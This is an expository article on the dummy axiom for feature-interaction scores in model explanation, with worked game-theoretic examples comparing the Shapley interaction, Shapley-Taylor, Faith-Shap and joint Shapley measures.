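# The dummy axiom for feature interactions: stating it, justifying it and checking it

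## Features as players, and what an interaction is

The dummy axiom for feature interactions is a requirement on methods that explain a machine-learning model's output. If an input feature adds the same amount to the output no matter which other features are present, the method must report zero interaction between that feature and all the others.

Suppose a model reads a film review and returns a sentiment score, positive for praise and negative for complaint. The word "matinee" raises the score by 0.1 whatever other words the review contains. On its own, "good" raises the score by 0.6 and "not" lowers it by 0.1. If these effects added up, "not good" would raise the score by 0.5, but it actually lowers the score by 0.5. An interaction score is meant to measure this gap of 1.0, which neither word produces alone. The dummy axiom allows a method to assign a large interaction between "not" and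 "good", but requires it to assign zero interaction between "matinee" and either word.

Negation is a natural test case for real models too. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) think a sentiment network needs fixing if it shows no interaction between a negating word and the word it modifies. They measured interactions in a convolutional network trained on movie reviews. For the negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction was 0.778 of the total change in the score. In a review that begins "A crisp psychological drama", the word "A" had almost no effect by itself, but its interaction with "crisp" was 0.48, so it was far from a dummy. They attribute this interaction to "crisp" counting for more at the start of a review.

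### From a model to a game

The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how the payout to a group depends on who takes part. Here the players are the features of one input to a trained model, such as a single review. The features are numbered 1 to n, and N is the full set. For every subset S of N, v(S) is the model's output when the features outside S are treated as absent. The function v is called the game, or value function. Game theorists call a set of players a coalition, and v(S) the worth of the coalition S.

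Most models cannot run on an input with missing features, so the analyst has to replace absent features with some value. Dhamdhere and colleagues set the embedding of an absent word (the vector that represents it inside the network) to zero. In a random forest that predicted Boston house prices, they replaced an absent feature with its average over the training data. A different replacement defines a different game, and a feature that is a dummy in one game may not be a dummy in the other.

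Each game is defined for a single input, so "matinee" could be a dummy in one review and not in the next. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that most work on interactions in statistics and machine learning instead concerns whole data sets. The number of subsets in a game doubles with each added feature. Three features have 8 subsets, the thirteen features of the house-price data have 8,192, and a review of twenty words has more than a million. For their text models, Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore used a single-feature method to pick out a few influential words and computed interactions only among those.

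Game theorists usually require v(∅) = 0, and *shapiq* (2024), which describes a software package for computing interaction scores, applies the same convention in machine learning. A model seldom returns exactly zero for an empty input, but subtracting v(∅) from every value of v makes v(∅) zero without changing the differences between values.

Here is a game small enough to work through by hand. The label 12 is short for the set {1, 2}, and so on.

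| Features present | ∅ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Features 1 and 2 might be two words that reinforce each other, and feature 3 a word like "matinee".

### Marginal contributions and discrete derivatives

The marginal contribution of feature i to a set S that lacks it is v(S∪i) − v(S), the change in output when i joins. For feature 3 in the table there are four such changes:

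- joining ∅: 1 − 0 = 1
- joining {1}: 3 − 2 = 1
- joining {2}: 4 − 3 = 1
- joining {1, 2}: 10 − 9 = 1

Feature 3 always adds 1, which makes it a dummy feature. If it always added 0, it would be a null feature, a special case of a dummy. Feature 1 is neither, because it adds 2 when feature 2 is absent and 6 when feature 2 is present.

The obvious first way to measure how i and j work together is to compare v(ij) with v(i) + v(j). *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) introduces interaction this way, as the added value of cooperation. Grabisch and Roubens (1999) start with the same comparison in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, but argue that it leaves out what happens when i and j join features that are already present.

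A model that Dhamdhere and colleagues use for another purpose shows why this matters. Its output is the number of its three features that are present, plus a bonus c if all three are. Features 1 and 2 alone give 2, the sum of their separate effects, so the first try finds no interaction. But when feature 3 is present, the output includes the bonus c only if features 1 and 2 are both present too.

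The remedy is to make the comparison against every possible background T, meaning every set of features that contains neither i nor j. This gives the discrete derivative of the pair at T:

v(T∪ij) − v(T∪i) − v(T∪j) + v(T)

The four terms form two differences. The first, v(T∪ij) − v(T∪i), is what j adds when i is present, and the second, v(T∪j) − v(T), is what j adds when i is absent. The discrete derivative is the first minus the second, so it is the change in j's marginal contribution due to i. The formula is symmetric in i and j, so it is also the change in i's marginal contribution due to j.

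For the pair {1, 2} in the table, the only possible backgrounds are the empty set and {3}:

- feature 3 absent: v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅) = 9 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 4
- feature 3 present: v(123) − v(13) − v(23) + v(3) = 10 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 4

For the pair {1, 3} the background is either empty or {2}:

- feature 2 absent: v(13) − v(1) − v(3) + v(∅) = 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0
- feature 2 present: v(123) − v(12) − v(23) + v(2) = 10 − 9 − 4 + 3 = 0

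So features 1 and 2 together produce 4 more than the sum of their separate effects, whether or not the remaining feature is present. The pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} produce nothing extra in either case.

People usually interpret a positive derivative as complementarity and a negative one as redundancy, meaning that the two features partly do the same job. But a negative derivative can also occur when one feature reverses the effect of the other. For "not" and "good" with no other word present, the derivative is −0.5 + 0.1 − 0.6 + 0 = −1.0 because "not" reverses "good".

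Larger sets need no new idea. Just as the derivative of a pair compares a marginal contribution with and without a second feature, the derivative of a triple compares the derivative of a pair with and without a third. In general, for any set S and a further feature i,

(derivative of S∪i at T) = (derivative of S at T∪i) − (derivative of S at T)

The derivative of S at T is the sum of (−1)^(s−l) v(T∪L) over all subsets L of S, where s and l are the sizes of S and L. The sum has 2^s terms, so a pair has four and a triple has eight. In the table, the derivative of {1, 2} is 4 without feature 3 and 4 with it, so the derivative of {1, 2, 3} is 4 − 4 = 0. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, warn against reading too much into such a zero. It means that the three features have no simultaneous interaction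 against that background, but two of them may still interact strongly, as features 1 and 2 do here.

### Synergies

With an empty background, the discrete derivative of S is the synergy of S, written m(S). It is the part of v that arises only when all of S is present. Combinatorialists call these numbers the Möbius transform, and game theorists call them Harsanyi dividends. The quickest way to compute them is to work up from the smallest sets, subtracting the synergies of all proper subsets of S from v(S) to get m(S).

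In the table, the synergies of the single features are their own values, m(1) = 2, m(2) = 3 and m(3) = 1. For the pair {1, 2} the subtraction gives 9 − 2 − 3 = 4. For {1, 3} it gives 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, for {2, 3} it gives 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, and for all three features 10 − 2 − 3 − 1 − 4 = 0. Adding the pieces back together recovers the game:

v(S) = the sum of m(T) over all subsets T of S

For instance, v(12) = 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. Each set of features T contributes m(T) to the game's value once every member of T is present. In this game, only four sets contribute anything.

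Synergies also explain why a discrete derivative can depend on its background. Fujimoto and colleagues give the derivative of S at T as the sum of m(S∪L) over all subsets L of T. This sum includes the synergy of S itself and of every larger set formed by adding background features to S. In the model with the bonus c, the synergy of {1, 2} is 0 and the synergy of all three features is c, so the derivative of {1, 2} goes from 0 to c when feature 3 is added to the background. In the table, no synergy involves more than two features, so the background makes no difference.

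### From a score for each feature to a score for each set

The best-known way to summarise a game is the Shapley value, which gives one number to each feature. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output when the features are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In the table, feature 1 adds 2 in the half of the orders where it comes before feature 2 and 6 in the other half, so its value is 4. Feature 2 gets 5 and feature 3 gets 1. The three values add up to 10, the output with all the features present.

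In a different game, features 1, 2 and 3 always add 4, 5 and 1, and no features interact. Its Shapley values are also 4, 5 and 1, so a reader who sees only the three numbers cannot tell the two games apart. Grabisch and Roubens complain that values in general measure what a player adds on average without showing why a player's value is large.

An interaction index assigns a number to each set of features. This number is usually a weighted average of the set's discrete derivatives over all backgrounds, and indices of this kind differ in their weights. For a pair, the Shapley interaction index gives the same total weight to each background size, from 0 to n − 2 features, and divides it equally among the backgrounds of that size. In the table, each pair's derivative is constant across backgrounds, so any weights that add up to 1 give {1, 2} a score of 4 and {1, 3} a score of 0.

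Grabisch and Roubens let such an index return an ordinary value for a single player. They admit that the "interaction" of one player has no intuitive meaning, but the same formula, applied to a set with one member, averages that player's marginal contributions. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* accordingly treats an attribution as an interaction index of order 1, where the order of explanation is the size of the largest sets that get a score. At order 2, a method scores both single features and pairs.

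Besides the dummy axiom, three conditions are common in this literature. An index is linear if its score for a weighted sum of games is the same weighted sum of its scores for the individual games. It is symmetric if renaming the features only renames the scores, so that interchangeable features get equal scores. It is efficient if all its scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the change in output from the empty input to the full one.

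Some well-known interaction indices satisfy efficiency and others don't. In the model with the bonus c, the derivative of each pair is 0 or c, depending on the third feature. The Shapley interaction index weights the two cases equally and gives each pair c/2, so the three pairs total 3c/2 instead of c. Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley–Taylor index gives the empty background twice the weight of the other at order 2, so each pair gets c/3 and the total is c.

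For single features, the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies the dummy, linearity, symmetry and efficiency axioms. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the same four axioms do not determine a unique index for higher-order interactions, and researchers have proposed various further axioms to narrow the choice.

### Where the idea came from

Guillermo Owen defined the pair index in 1972, in an article on extending games from sets to continuous variables. The article attracted so little notice that Toshiaki Murofushi and S. Soneda arrived at the same index twenty years later. According to Marichal and Roubens, in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, Murofushi and Soneda borrowed from multiattribute utility theory, the study of choices that involve several criteria, and presented the index in Japanese at a 1993 symposium on fuzzy systems in Sapporo.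 Grabisch then extended it to larger sets, and in 1999 he and Roubens gave it a foundation in axioms, with linearity, dummy and symmetry as the common base. They wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had considered interaction in cooperative game theory, although their reference list includes Owen's 1972 article. Fujimoto and colleagues later credited Owen with what was probably the first attempt. The index entered machine learning through work on tree models, which Dhamdhere and colleagues cite as a precedent for their own. Dhamdhere and colleagues kept the three base axioms of Grabisch and Roubens, added efficiency, and applied the resulting index to models for sentiment, house prices and reading comprehension. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a paper on approximating such scores with tensor networks, still defines its pair interactions with the weights from Owen's formula.

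## Stating the axiom exactly

Grabisch and Roubens call a feature i a dummy if v(S∪i) = v(S) + v(i) for every set S that does not contain i. They require v(∅) = 0, so v(i) is the amount that i adds to the empty set, and the equation means that i adds this same amount to every other set. Write I(S) for the score that an interaction index gives to the set S. Their dummy axiom then has two parts. If i is a dummy,

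- (i) I(i) = v(i)
- (ii) I(S∪i) = 0 for every non-empty set S without i

In the three-feature example, feature 3 always adds 1, so part (i) requires a score of 1 for feature 3 alone, and part (ii) requires zero for {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The axiom does not restrict I(1), I(2) or I(12), because neither feature 1 nor feature 2 is a dummy. An index that gives each single feature its Shapley value and every larger set zero would satisfy both parts, but it would miss the 4 that features 1 and 2 produce together.

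Grabisch and Roubens start with part (ii), which covers sets of two or more players. They argue that nobody has a reason to cooperate, or to avoid cooperating, with a player whose contribution never changes. They add part (i) after extending the index to single players.

Part (i) rules out some plausible ways of scoring single players. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* considers giving each player the average worth of the sets it belongs to. In its example with three players, player 1 always adds exactly 1 but gets a score of 4.25. If player 2 added 3 more to every set it joined, player 1's score would rise to 5.75, even though player 1 would still add 1.

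When every feature is a dummy, the axiom fixes the score of every non-empty set. If features 1, 2 and 3 always add 4, 5 and 1 respectively, those are their individual scores, and every pair and the triple score zero. If the order of explanation is 2, {1, 2, 3} has no score, so part (ii) covers only pairs. At order 1, only part (i) applies.

### The version for null features

The "interaction dummy" axiom in *Faith-Shap* covers only null features. If v(S∪i) = v(S) for every S without i, then every set that contains i, up to the order of explanation, must get a score of zero, including {i} itself.

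The null version leaves out dummies that add a nonzero constant. Feature 3 in the example adds 1, so this version alone does not restrict any of its scores.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* points out that researchers use "dummy" for both versions of the axiom, and keeps the name "Null" for the weaker one. Dhamdhere and colleagues use both meanings in a single paper. In their summary of the Shapley value's axioms, a dummy is a feature that adds zero to every set, but in their formal axiom for interactions it may add any constant. So when someone claims that a method "satisfies dummy", it is worth checking which condition on v they mean.

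Some indices satisfy the null version but not the dummy axiom. Suppose an index scores each set by multiplying the Shapley values of its members. A null feature has a Shapley value of zero, so every set that contains it scores zero and the null version holds. In the three-feature example, the Shapley values are 4, 5 and 1, so {1, 3} scores 4 × 1 = 4. But feature 3 is a dummy, so part (ii) requires that score to be zero.

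### Why the null version is enough for linear indices

The product index fails because it is not linear. For a linear index, the null version implies part (ii). The proof writes the game as a sum of two games, one in which the dummy contributes nothing and one in which only the dummy contributes.

Let i be a dummy that always adds v(i). Define a game a by a(S) = v(i) if S contains i, and a(S) = 0 otherwise. Let w = v − a be what remains of v. For the three-feature example and i = 3, the pieces are:

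| Features present | ∅ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The argument then takes three steps.

1. In w, feature i is null. When i joins a set, v goes up by v(i) and so does a, so their difference stays the same. By the null version, every set that contains i scores zero in w.
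2. In a, every feature other than i is null, because a depends only on whether i is present. By the null version, every set that contains some feature other than i scores zero in a.
3. Take any non-empty S without i. The set S∪i contains i, so it scores zero in w. It also contains another feature, so it scores zero in a. Since v = w + a and the index is linear, its score in v is 0 + 0 = 0.

The argument does not prove part (i). The set {i} scores zero in w, but it contains no feature other than i, so linearity and the null version do not determine its score in a. For example, an index that gives each single feature twice its Shapley value and every larger set zero is linear and satisfies the null version, but it gives feature 3 a score of 2 where part (i) requires 1.

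Part (i) follows if we also assume efficiency. In the game a, every non-empty set other than {i} scores zero, so {i} must receive the whole change in output, v(i). *Faith-Shap* assumes linearity and efficiency alongside the weaker axiom, and the three together give both parts of Grabisch and Roubens' axiom. The Shapley interaction index is not efficient in this sense, so for that index part (i) would have to be checked separately, even given the null version and linearity.

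### Continuous inputs

In a game, each feature is either present or absent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, work directly with a model F whose inputs can take any value in a range. They compare an input x with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of all features. They call a feature x_i null if changing x_i alone never changes F, whatever values the other inputs have. Their Null Feature axiom assigns zero to every set that contains a null feature.

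Like the axiom in *Faith-Shap*, this leaves out features that add a constant other than zero. It also leaves out features that make no difference when they switch between their baseline and input values but do make a difference at values in between. For example, take the baseline (0, 0), the input (1, 1) and the model

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁x₂(1 − x₂)

The term x₁x₂(1 − x₂) is zero when x₂ is 0 or 1, so the baseline game has v(∅) = 0, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 1. Feature 2 is null in this game because adding it to ∅ or {1} doesn't change the value. But F still depends on x₂, since the output is 1.25 instead of 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. The Null Feature axiom therefore doesn't apply.

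Methods can disagree about such a feature. Any index that works from the game alone and satisfies the null version gives {1, 2} a score of zero. Integrated Hessians scores a pair by a weighted average of the model's mixed second derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the score also depends on the model's values between those points. By Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's formulas, the pair scores 1/2 for the term x₁x₂ and 4/9 for the term x₁x₂². F has the first term with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so the pair's score is 1/2 − 4/9 = 1/18.

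This score is consistent with the Null Feature axiom but not with the version for games. Someone who only wants to know what happens when feature 2 goes from absent to present would count the score as an error, but someone who also cares about the values in between would not. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list a "binary dummy" axiom separately from Null Feature, so a claim about one does not carry over to the other.

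The proof for linear indices carries over. Suppose F is the sum of a function g of x_i alone and a function h of the other features. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* calls x_i an additive variable in this case. Every other feature is null in g, and x_i is null in h, so a linear method that satisfies Null Feature gives zero to every set that combines x_i with other features. If the method's scores also add up to F(x) − F(x′), then the score for x_i by itself is g(x_i) − g(x_i′).

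### The axiom in terms of synergies

A feature i is a dummy exactly when the synergy m(T) is zero for every set T that contains i and at least one other feature. If m(i) is also zero, the feature is null.

The proof uses Fujimoto and colleagues' formula for discrete derivatives. For a single feature i, the formula gives the marginal contribution of i to S as the sum of m(L∪i) over all subsets L of S. The empty subset contributes m(i), whatever S is. If every larger synergy containing i is zero, the other terms are all zero, so i adds m(i) to every set and is a dummy.

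For the converse, suppose i is a dummy. It adds m(i) to the empty set, so it adds m(i) to every set. Its contribution to {j} is m(i) + m(ij), so m(ij) = 0. Its contribution to {j, k} is m(i) + m(ij) + m(ik) + m(ijk). The pair synergies are zero, so m(ijk) is zero too. The same step works for sets of four features, then five, and so on.

It may be easier to see this with the game written as a polynomial, as Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, do. Let x_i be 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The three-feature example becomes

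v = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + 4x₁x₂

The coefficients are the synergies. Feature 3 is a dummy because x₃ appears only in a term of its own. A null feature would not appear in any term.

A feature can have zero synergy with every other single feature and still not be a dummy. The model with the bonus c has the polynomial x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + cx₁x₂x₃. All its pair synergies are zero, but when c is not zero, none of the features is a dummy, because each adds 1 to the empty set and 1 + c to the other two together. A feature among n features is a dummy only if all 2^(n−1) − 1 synergies between it and one or more other features are zero. That is 3 synergies when n = 3, and 524,287 when n = 20.

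### Two errors in stating the axiom

In the February 2020 version of their paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues state part (ii) in a way that contradicts part (i). They require a score of zero for every set S that contains the dummy i, including {i} itself, but part (i) requires {i} to score v(i). In the three-feature example, feature 3 would need to score both 1 and 0. No index can satisfy this version of the axiom, except in games where every dummy is null.

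The error does not affect their index. Their proof that the Shapley–Taylor index satisfies the axiom gives v(i) for the single feature. For a larger set, they write its discrete derivative as the difference between two derivatives of the set without i, one with i in the background and one without. If i is a dummy, these two derivatives are equal, so the difference is zero. Adding Grabisch and Roubens's condition that S∪i has at least one member besides i is enough to correct the axiom.

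Their statement also uses the test v(S∪i) = v(S) + v(i) without requiring v(∅) = 0. Suppose the model in the three-feature example returns 5 for an empty input, so that every value in the table goes up by 5, and has a feature 4 that never changes the output. Then v(1) = 7, v(4) = 5 and v(14) = 7. Feature 4 is null, but it fails the test because v(1) + v(4) = 12, not 7.

Every feature fails the test when v(∅) is not zero, because for S = ∅ the test becomes v(i) = v(∅) + v(i). No feature is then a dummy, so an axiom that begins "if i is a dummy" never applies, and every index satisfies it in such a game, however it treats feature 4.

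Marichal and Mathonet drop the requirement v(∅) = 0 and correct the test to

v(S∪i) = v(S) + v(i) − v(∅)

Feature 4 now passes, since 7 + 5 − 5 = 7. Feature 3 also passes, since v(3) = 6 and v(13) = 8 = 7 + 6 − 5. Part (i) needs the same correction and becomes I(i) = v(i) − v(∅). Otherwise it would give feature 3 a score of 6 when the feature adds only 1. The null version needs no correction because it compares v(S∪i) directly with v(S).

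Subtracting v(∅) from the whole game before applying the axiom works just as well. If an index is linear and satisfies the null version, the subtraction does not change the score of any non-empty set. The subtraction removes a constant game, in which every feature is null, so every non-empty set scores zero.

### From single features to groups

The axiom can force a score to be zero in a game that has no dummy features at all. Consider a model with four features and the game

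v = [1, 2 present] + [3, 4 present]

where each bracket is 1 if both of its features are present and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 adds 0 to the empty set but 1 to {2}, so it is not a dummy, and the same goes for the other three features. Taken alone, the dummy axiom does not restrict any score in this game.

If the index is linear, the axiom does give {1, 3} a score of zero. Features 3 and 4 are null in the game [1, 2 present], and features 1 and 2 are null in the game [3, 4 present]. The set {1, 3} contains a null feature in each game, so it scores zero in both. Linearity adds the two scores, which gives I(13) = 0. The same reasoning gives zero to {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {2, 4}, all four triples and the full set. Of the eleven sets with two or more features, only {1, 2} and {3, 4} may get a score other than zero.

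Marichal and Mathonet prove this in general with the notion of a dummy coalition. A group S is a dummy coalition if

v(R∪T) = v(R) + v(T) − v(∅)

for every set R inside the group and every set T outside it. They show that this holds exactly when v is the sum of two games, one where only members of S have any effect and one where only the other features do. It follows that any set with members both inside and outside S has zero interaction. They prove this for their weighted Banzhaf indices, in which each feature has a fixed probability of being in the background. But the proof needs only linearity and the null version, so it holds for every index with these two properties.

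In terms of synergies, S is a dummy coalition when m(T) = 0 for every T that contains features both inside and outside S. The definition is symmetric, so if S is a dummy coalition, so is the set of all remaining features. A dummy feature is a dummy coalition with one member.

Fujimoto and colleagues use the same name for a looser condition. They require v(T∪S) = v(T) + v(S) for every T outside the group, which tests the group only as a whole. In the game

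v = [1, 3 present] − [2, 3 present]

the group {1, 2} passes their test. Its own value is 0, and adding both of its members to {3} changes the output from 0 to 1 − 1 = 0. But v(13) is 1 while v(1) and v(3) are both 0, so feature 1 interacts with feature 3. The effects of features 1 and 2 merely cancel when both are present. The discrete derivative of {1, 3} is 1 with or without feature 2, and any weighted average with weights that add up to 1 gives the pair a score of 1. Zero interaction across the boundary of a group therefore follows only from Marichal and Mathonet's stricter definition. For single features, the two definitions agree.

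Fujimoto and colleagues generalise the axiom itself by means of partnerships. A partnership is a group P whose members have no effect until all of them are present, so v(S∪T) = v(T) whenever S is only part of P and T lies outside P. A dummy partnership is a partnership that also adds the constant amount v(P) to every set outside it. Such a group behaves like a single dummy feature. Their dummy partnership axiom requires

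- I(P) = v(P)
- I(S∪P) = 0 for every non-empty set S outside P

In the game with two brackets, {1, 2} is a dummy partnership with v(12) = 1, so the axiom gives it a score of 1 and gives zero to {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and the full set. The pair {1, 3} contains only part of each partnership, and its score of zero follows from linearity and the null version, not from this axiom alone.

For linear indices, the requirement I(S∪P) = 0 follows from the rule that any set containing a null feature scores 0. If P is a dummy partnership, v is the sum of two games. In the first, all members of P are null. The second equals v(P) when all of P is present and 0 otherwise, so every feature outside P is null. The set S∪P therefore contains a null feature in both games and scores 0 in each, so by linearity it scores 0 in v.

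The requirement I(P) = v(P) fixes the scale of the scores for groups, which the ordinary dummy axiom leaves open. An index that satisfies the ordinary axiom still satisfies it if we double the scores of all pairs, since zeros remain zeros and the scores of single features do not change. Fujimoto and colleagues justify their requirement by noting that the discrete derivative of a dummy partnership is v(P) against every background. Any average of these derivatives with weights that add to 1 therefore gives v(P).

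Some methods satisfy the dummy axiom but not its extension, the dummy partnership axiom. Recursive Shapley, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn work out in detail, applies the Shapley value twice to score pairs. In the game [1, 2 present], where neither feature does anything alone, it gives {1, 2} a score of 1/2 and each of the two features 1/4. The dummy partnership axiom requires the pair to get the full 1.

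## Deciding whether a method should satisfy the axiom

Some published measures give a non-zero score to a set of features that contains a dummy. Whether that is a fault depends on what the score is supposed to measure, and the arguments for the axiom differ in how much they prove.

### The argument from meaning

Grabisch and Roubens base part (ii) on the fact that a dummy's contribution never changes. In the three-feature example, anyone who knows that feature 3 adds 1 knows its whole effect on the output, so a score for {1, 3} would give them no further information.

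This argument is convincing if "interaction" means a change in marginal contribution. For linear indices, the axiom is equivalent to this meaning. Grabisch and Roubens prove that a linear index that satisfies part (ii) must score every set of two or more features by a weighted sum of the set's discrete derivatives. Conversely, any such sum is zero when the set contains a dummy. So the argument is more like a definition than evidence. Someone can reject the axiom without making a mistake in reasoning, but then has to say what the score measures instead.

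### The argument from additive models

A game is additive if the value of every set is the sum of its members' own values. A linear regression without product terms produces an additive game when absent features take fixed reference values and v(∅) is subtracted. So does a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. Every feature in an additive game is a dummy, so the axiom requires every set of two or more features to have an interaction of zero. Grabisch and Roubens state this result for linear indices. The null version of the axiom guarantees these zeros only for linear indices.

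This makes a new method easy to test, because the right answer for an additive model is known in advance. But a method can pass the test and still break the axiom. Suppose a linear index gives zero to every set of two or more features in every additive game, and i is a dummy in some other game v. As in the proof for the null version, we can write v as w + a, where i is null in w and only i has an effect in a. The game a is additive, so it adds nothing to the score of S∪i, which is therefore the same in v as in w.

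The additive-game result therefore removes i's constant contribution from the score. It doesn't settle how to score a set that contains a null feature along with features that interact with each other. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for such a set. *A Measure of Synergy in Coalitions* (Rahwan, Michalak and Wooldridge, 2014) keeps the score that the set had without the null feature. *Coopetitive Index* (Aleandri and Dall'Aglio, 2025) shrinks that score, but not always to zero. Both measures give zero to every set of two or more features in an additive game, so the additive-game result alone is not enough to choose between them and the axiom.

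### The argument from use

Suppose an auditor examines a lending model that takes twenty inputs but uses only income. A method that gives a positive score to every pair and triple containing income reports 19 pairs and 171 triples. If the auditor reads these scores as interactions, they might spend days looking for how the model combines income with postcode, although the model ignores postcode. An index that satisfies the axiom gives all 190 sets a score of zero, provided that the unused inputs are dummies in the game. Whether they are dummies depends on how the analyst represents absent features.

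This is a good reason to want the axiom in a search for interactions, but an auditor might want to know other things too. If postcode lowers every applicant's score by 30 points regardless of the other inputs, it is a dummy and all its interactions are zero, but it still matters. Under part (i) of the axiom, postcode by itself gets a score of −30, which shows this effect. An auditor might also ask how much income and postcode matter as a group, and a positive score is then correct even if one of the two has no effect.

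### The parallel with regression

Consider the regression model

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

If the interaction coefficient b₁₂ is zero, a change in x₁ has the same effect on y whatever the value of x₂. The same holds in the game. With reference values r₁ and r₂ for absent features, the discrete derivative of {1, 2} is

b₁₂(x₁ − r₁)(x₂ − r₂)

and b₁₂ = 0 makes it zero. Someone who expects no interaction from a regression with b₁₂ = 0 should expect none from an index applied to the same model.

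The parallel is limited because a regression coefficient describes a whole data set and comes with a standard error, while the game describes one prediction of a fitted model. The derivative can also be zero when b₁₂ is not, for instance if x₁ equals its reference value. If the regression includes a product of three variables, b₁₂ = 0 does not rule out interaction between x₁ and x₂, as the model with the bonus c shows. A feature is a dummy at every input and for every choice of reference values only if all the coefficients on products that include it are zero.

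Regression also has a parallel for measures that break the axiom. An F-test checks whether a group of variables jointly improves the fit. The group {x₁, x₂} may pass because x₁ matters, even if x₂ is irrelevant, so passing does not show an interaction. Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021) take a similar approach to explaining models in *Joint Shapley Values*. They compare scores for single features to t-tests, which can mislead when variables are correlated, and propose a measure for sets. They mention F-tests as measures of joint significance, but note that F-tests penalise larger sets to avoid overfitting. Joint Shapley values do not need this penalty because the analyst computes them after training.

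### Joint Shapley values

Harris and colleagues replace the dummy axiom with a joint null axiom. If adding the whole set T never changes the output, so that v(S∪T) = v(S) for every S outside T, then T must score zero. The axiom does not constrain the score of a set in which only one member is null. Together with linearity, efficiency, and joint versions of anonymity and symmetry, it determines a unique score for every set whose size is at most the chosen order of explanation.

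We can interpret the scores by imagining that features arrive in groups. At order 2, each new group is equally likely to be any one or any two of the missing features. A set's score is the average amount it adds by arriving as one group, counting zero when it does not. With three features, six groups can come first, so each has probability 1/6. The weights for a single feature are 1/6 for the empty background, 1/18 for each background of one feature, and 5/18 for the background of two.

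In the three-feature example, {1, 3} adds 3 if it arrives first and 10 − 3 = 7 if it arrives after feature 2. Its score is

3 × 1/6 + 7 × 1/18 = 8/9

None of this comes from an interaction between features 1 and 3. The 3 is the sum of 2 from feature 1 and 1 from feature 3, and the 7 is 6 plus 1. Part (i) also fails. Feature 3 adds 1 whenever it arrives alone, which happens with probability 5/9, so its score is 5/9.

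Harris and colleagues showed the same effect in a simulation. They drew 50 observations of three independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and used the model f = x₁, which ignores x₂ and x₃. At order 3, averaging the absolute scores over the observations, x₁ scored 0.122, the pairs {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} each scored 0.049, and {x₂, x₃} scored zero. Each pair containing x₁ scored about 0.4 times as much as x₁ because x₁ arrives alone with probability 10/21 and with only x₂ with probability 4/21. Harris and colleagues say that only sets containing x₁ receive value, and that the value falls as the role of x₁ becomes more diluted. They do not read 0.049 as a measure of interaction, which would make it a false finding of the kind that worries the auditor.

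In a second part of their simulation, they fixed x₂ = 1 − x₁ and compared the models x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The measure gave {x₁, x₂} a score of zero in the first model, where the two features always cancel, and 0.098 in the second, where they reinforce each other. Both models are additive, so an interaction index that satisfies the axiom gives the pair zero in both. Those zeros are correct, since neither model combines the features in any special way, but they don't show that knowing both features is uninformative in the first model and very informative in the second.

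The two kinds of score can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose v(1) = v(2) = 1 and v(12) = 0. Together the features add nothing, so the joint null axiom gives the pair a score of zero. The pair's discrete derivative is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, because each feature cancels the other's contribution. Harris and colleagues use this kind of case to motivate their axiom, since they think a set that contributes nothing should score zero. That is reasonable for a measure of importance, but the −2 is more informative for someone looking for interactions.

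Their results for film reviews need careful interpretation for the same reason. In the review that says aficionados "won't be disappointed", the word "disappointed" scores −2 × 10⁻⁵ and the pair {won't, disappointed} scores 6 × 10⁻⁸. Harris and colleagues describe this change of sign as negation. But "won't" alone scores 6 × 10⁻⁵, which outweighs the negative score of "disappointed". An additive model with the same two single scores would also give the pair a positive score, so the positive sign is compatible with negation but does not demonstrate it.

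The choice of measure changed which pairs looked important when Harris and colleagues trained a random forest on the Boston house-price data and compared joint Shapley values with the Shapley–Taylor index. The two most important single features were the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents. At order 2, their pair had the third-largest joint Shapley value of all single features and pairs, but only the 16th-largest Shapley–Taylor interaction. At order 3, distance to employment centres and the share of lower-status residents had a large Shapley–Taylor score of 1.33, but a joint Shapley value of only 0.06. An analyst who used joint Shapley values to look for interactions would mostly find pairs of features that are important separately.

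### The generalised Shapley value

An older measure of the total contribution of a set S merges its members into one player and computes that player's ordinary Shapley value. Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto introduced it in 2007 as the generalised Shapley value. Kępczyński and Skibski (2026), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, give it a more descriptive name, the Merge Shapley value. In the three-feature example, {1, 3} adds 3 when feature 2 is absent and 7 when it is present. The two cases have equal weight, so the score is 5.

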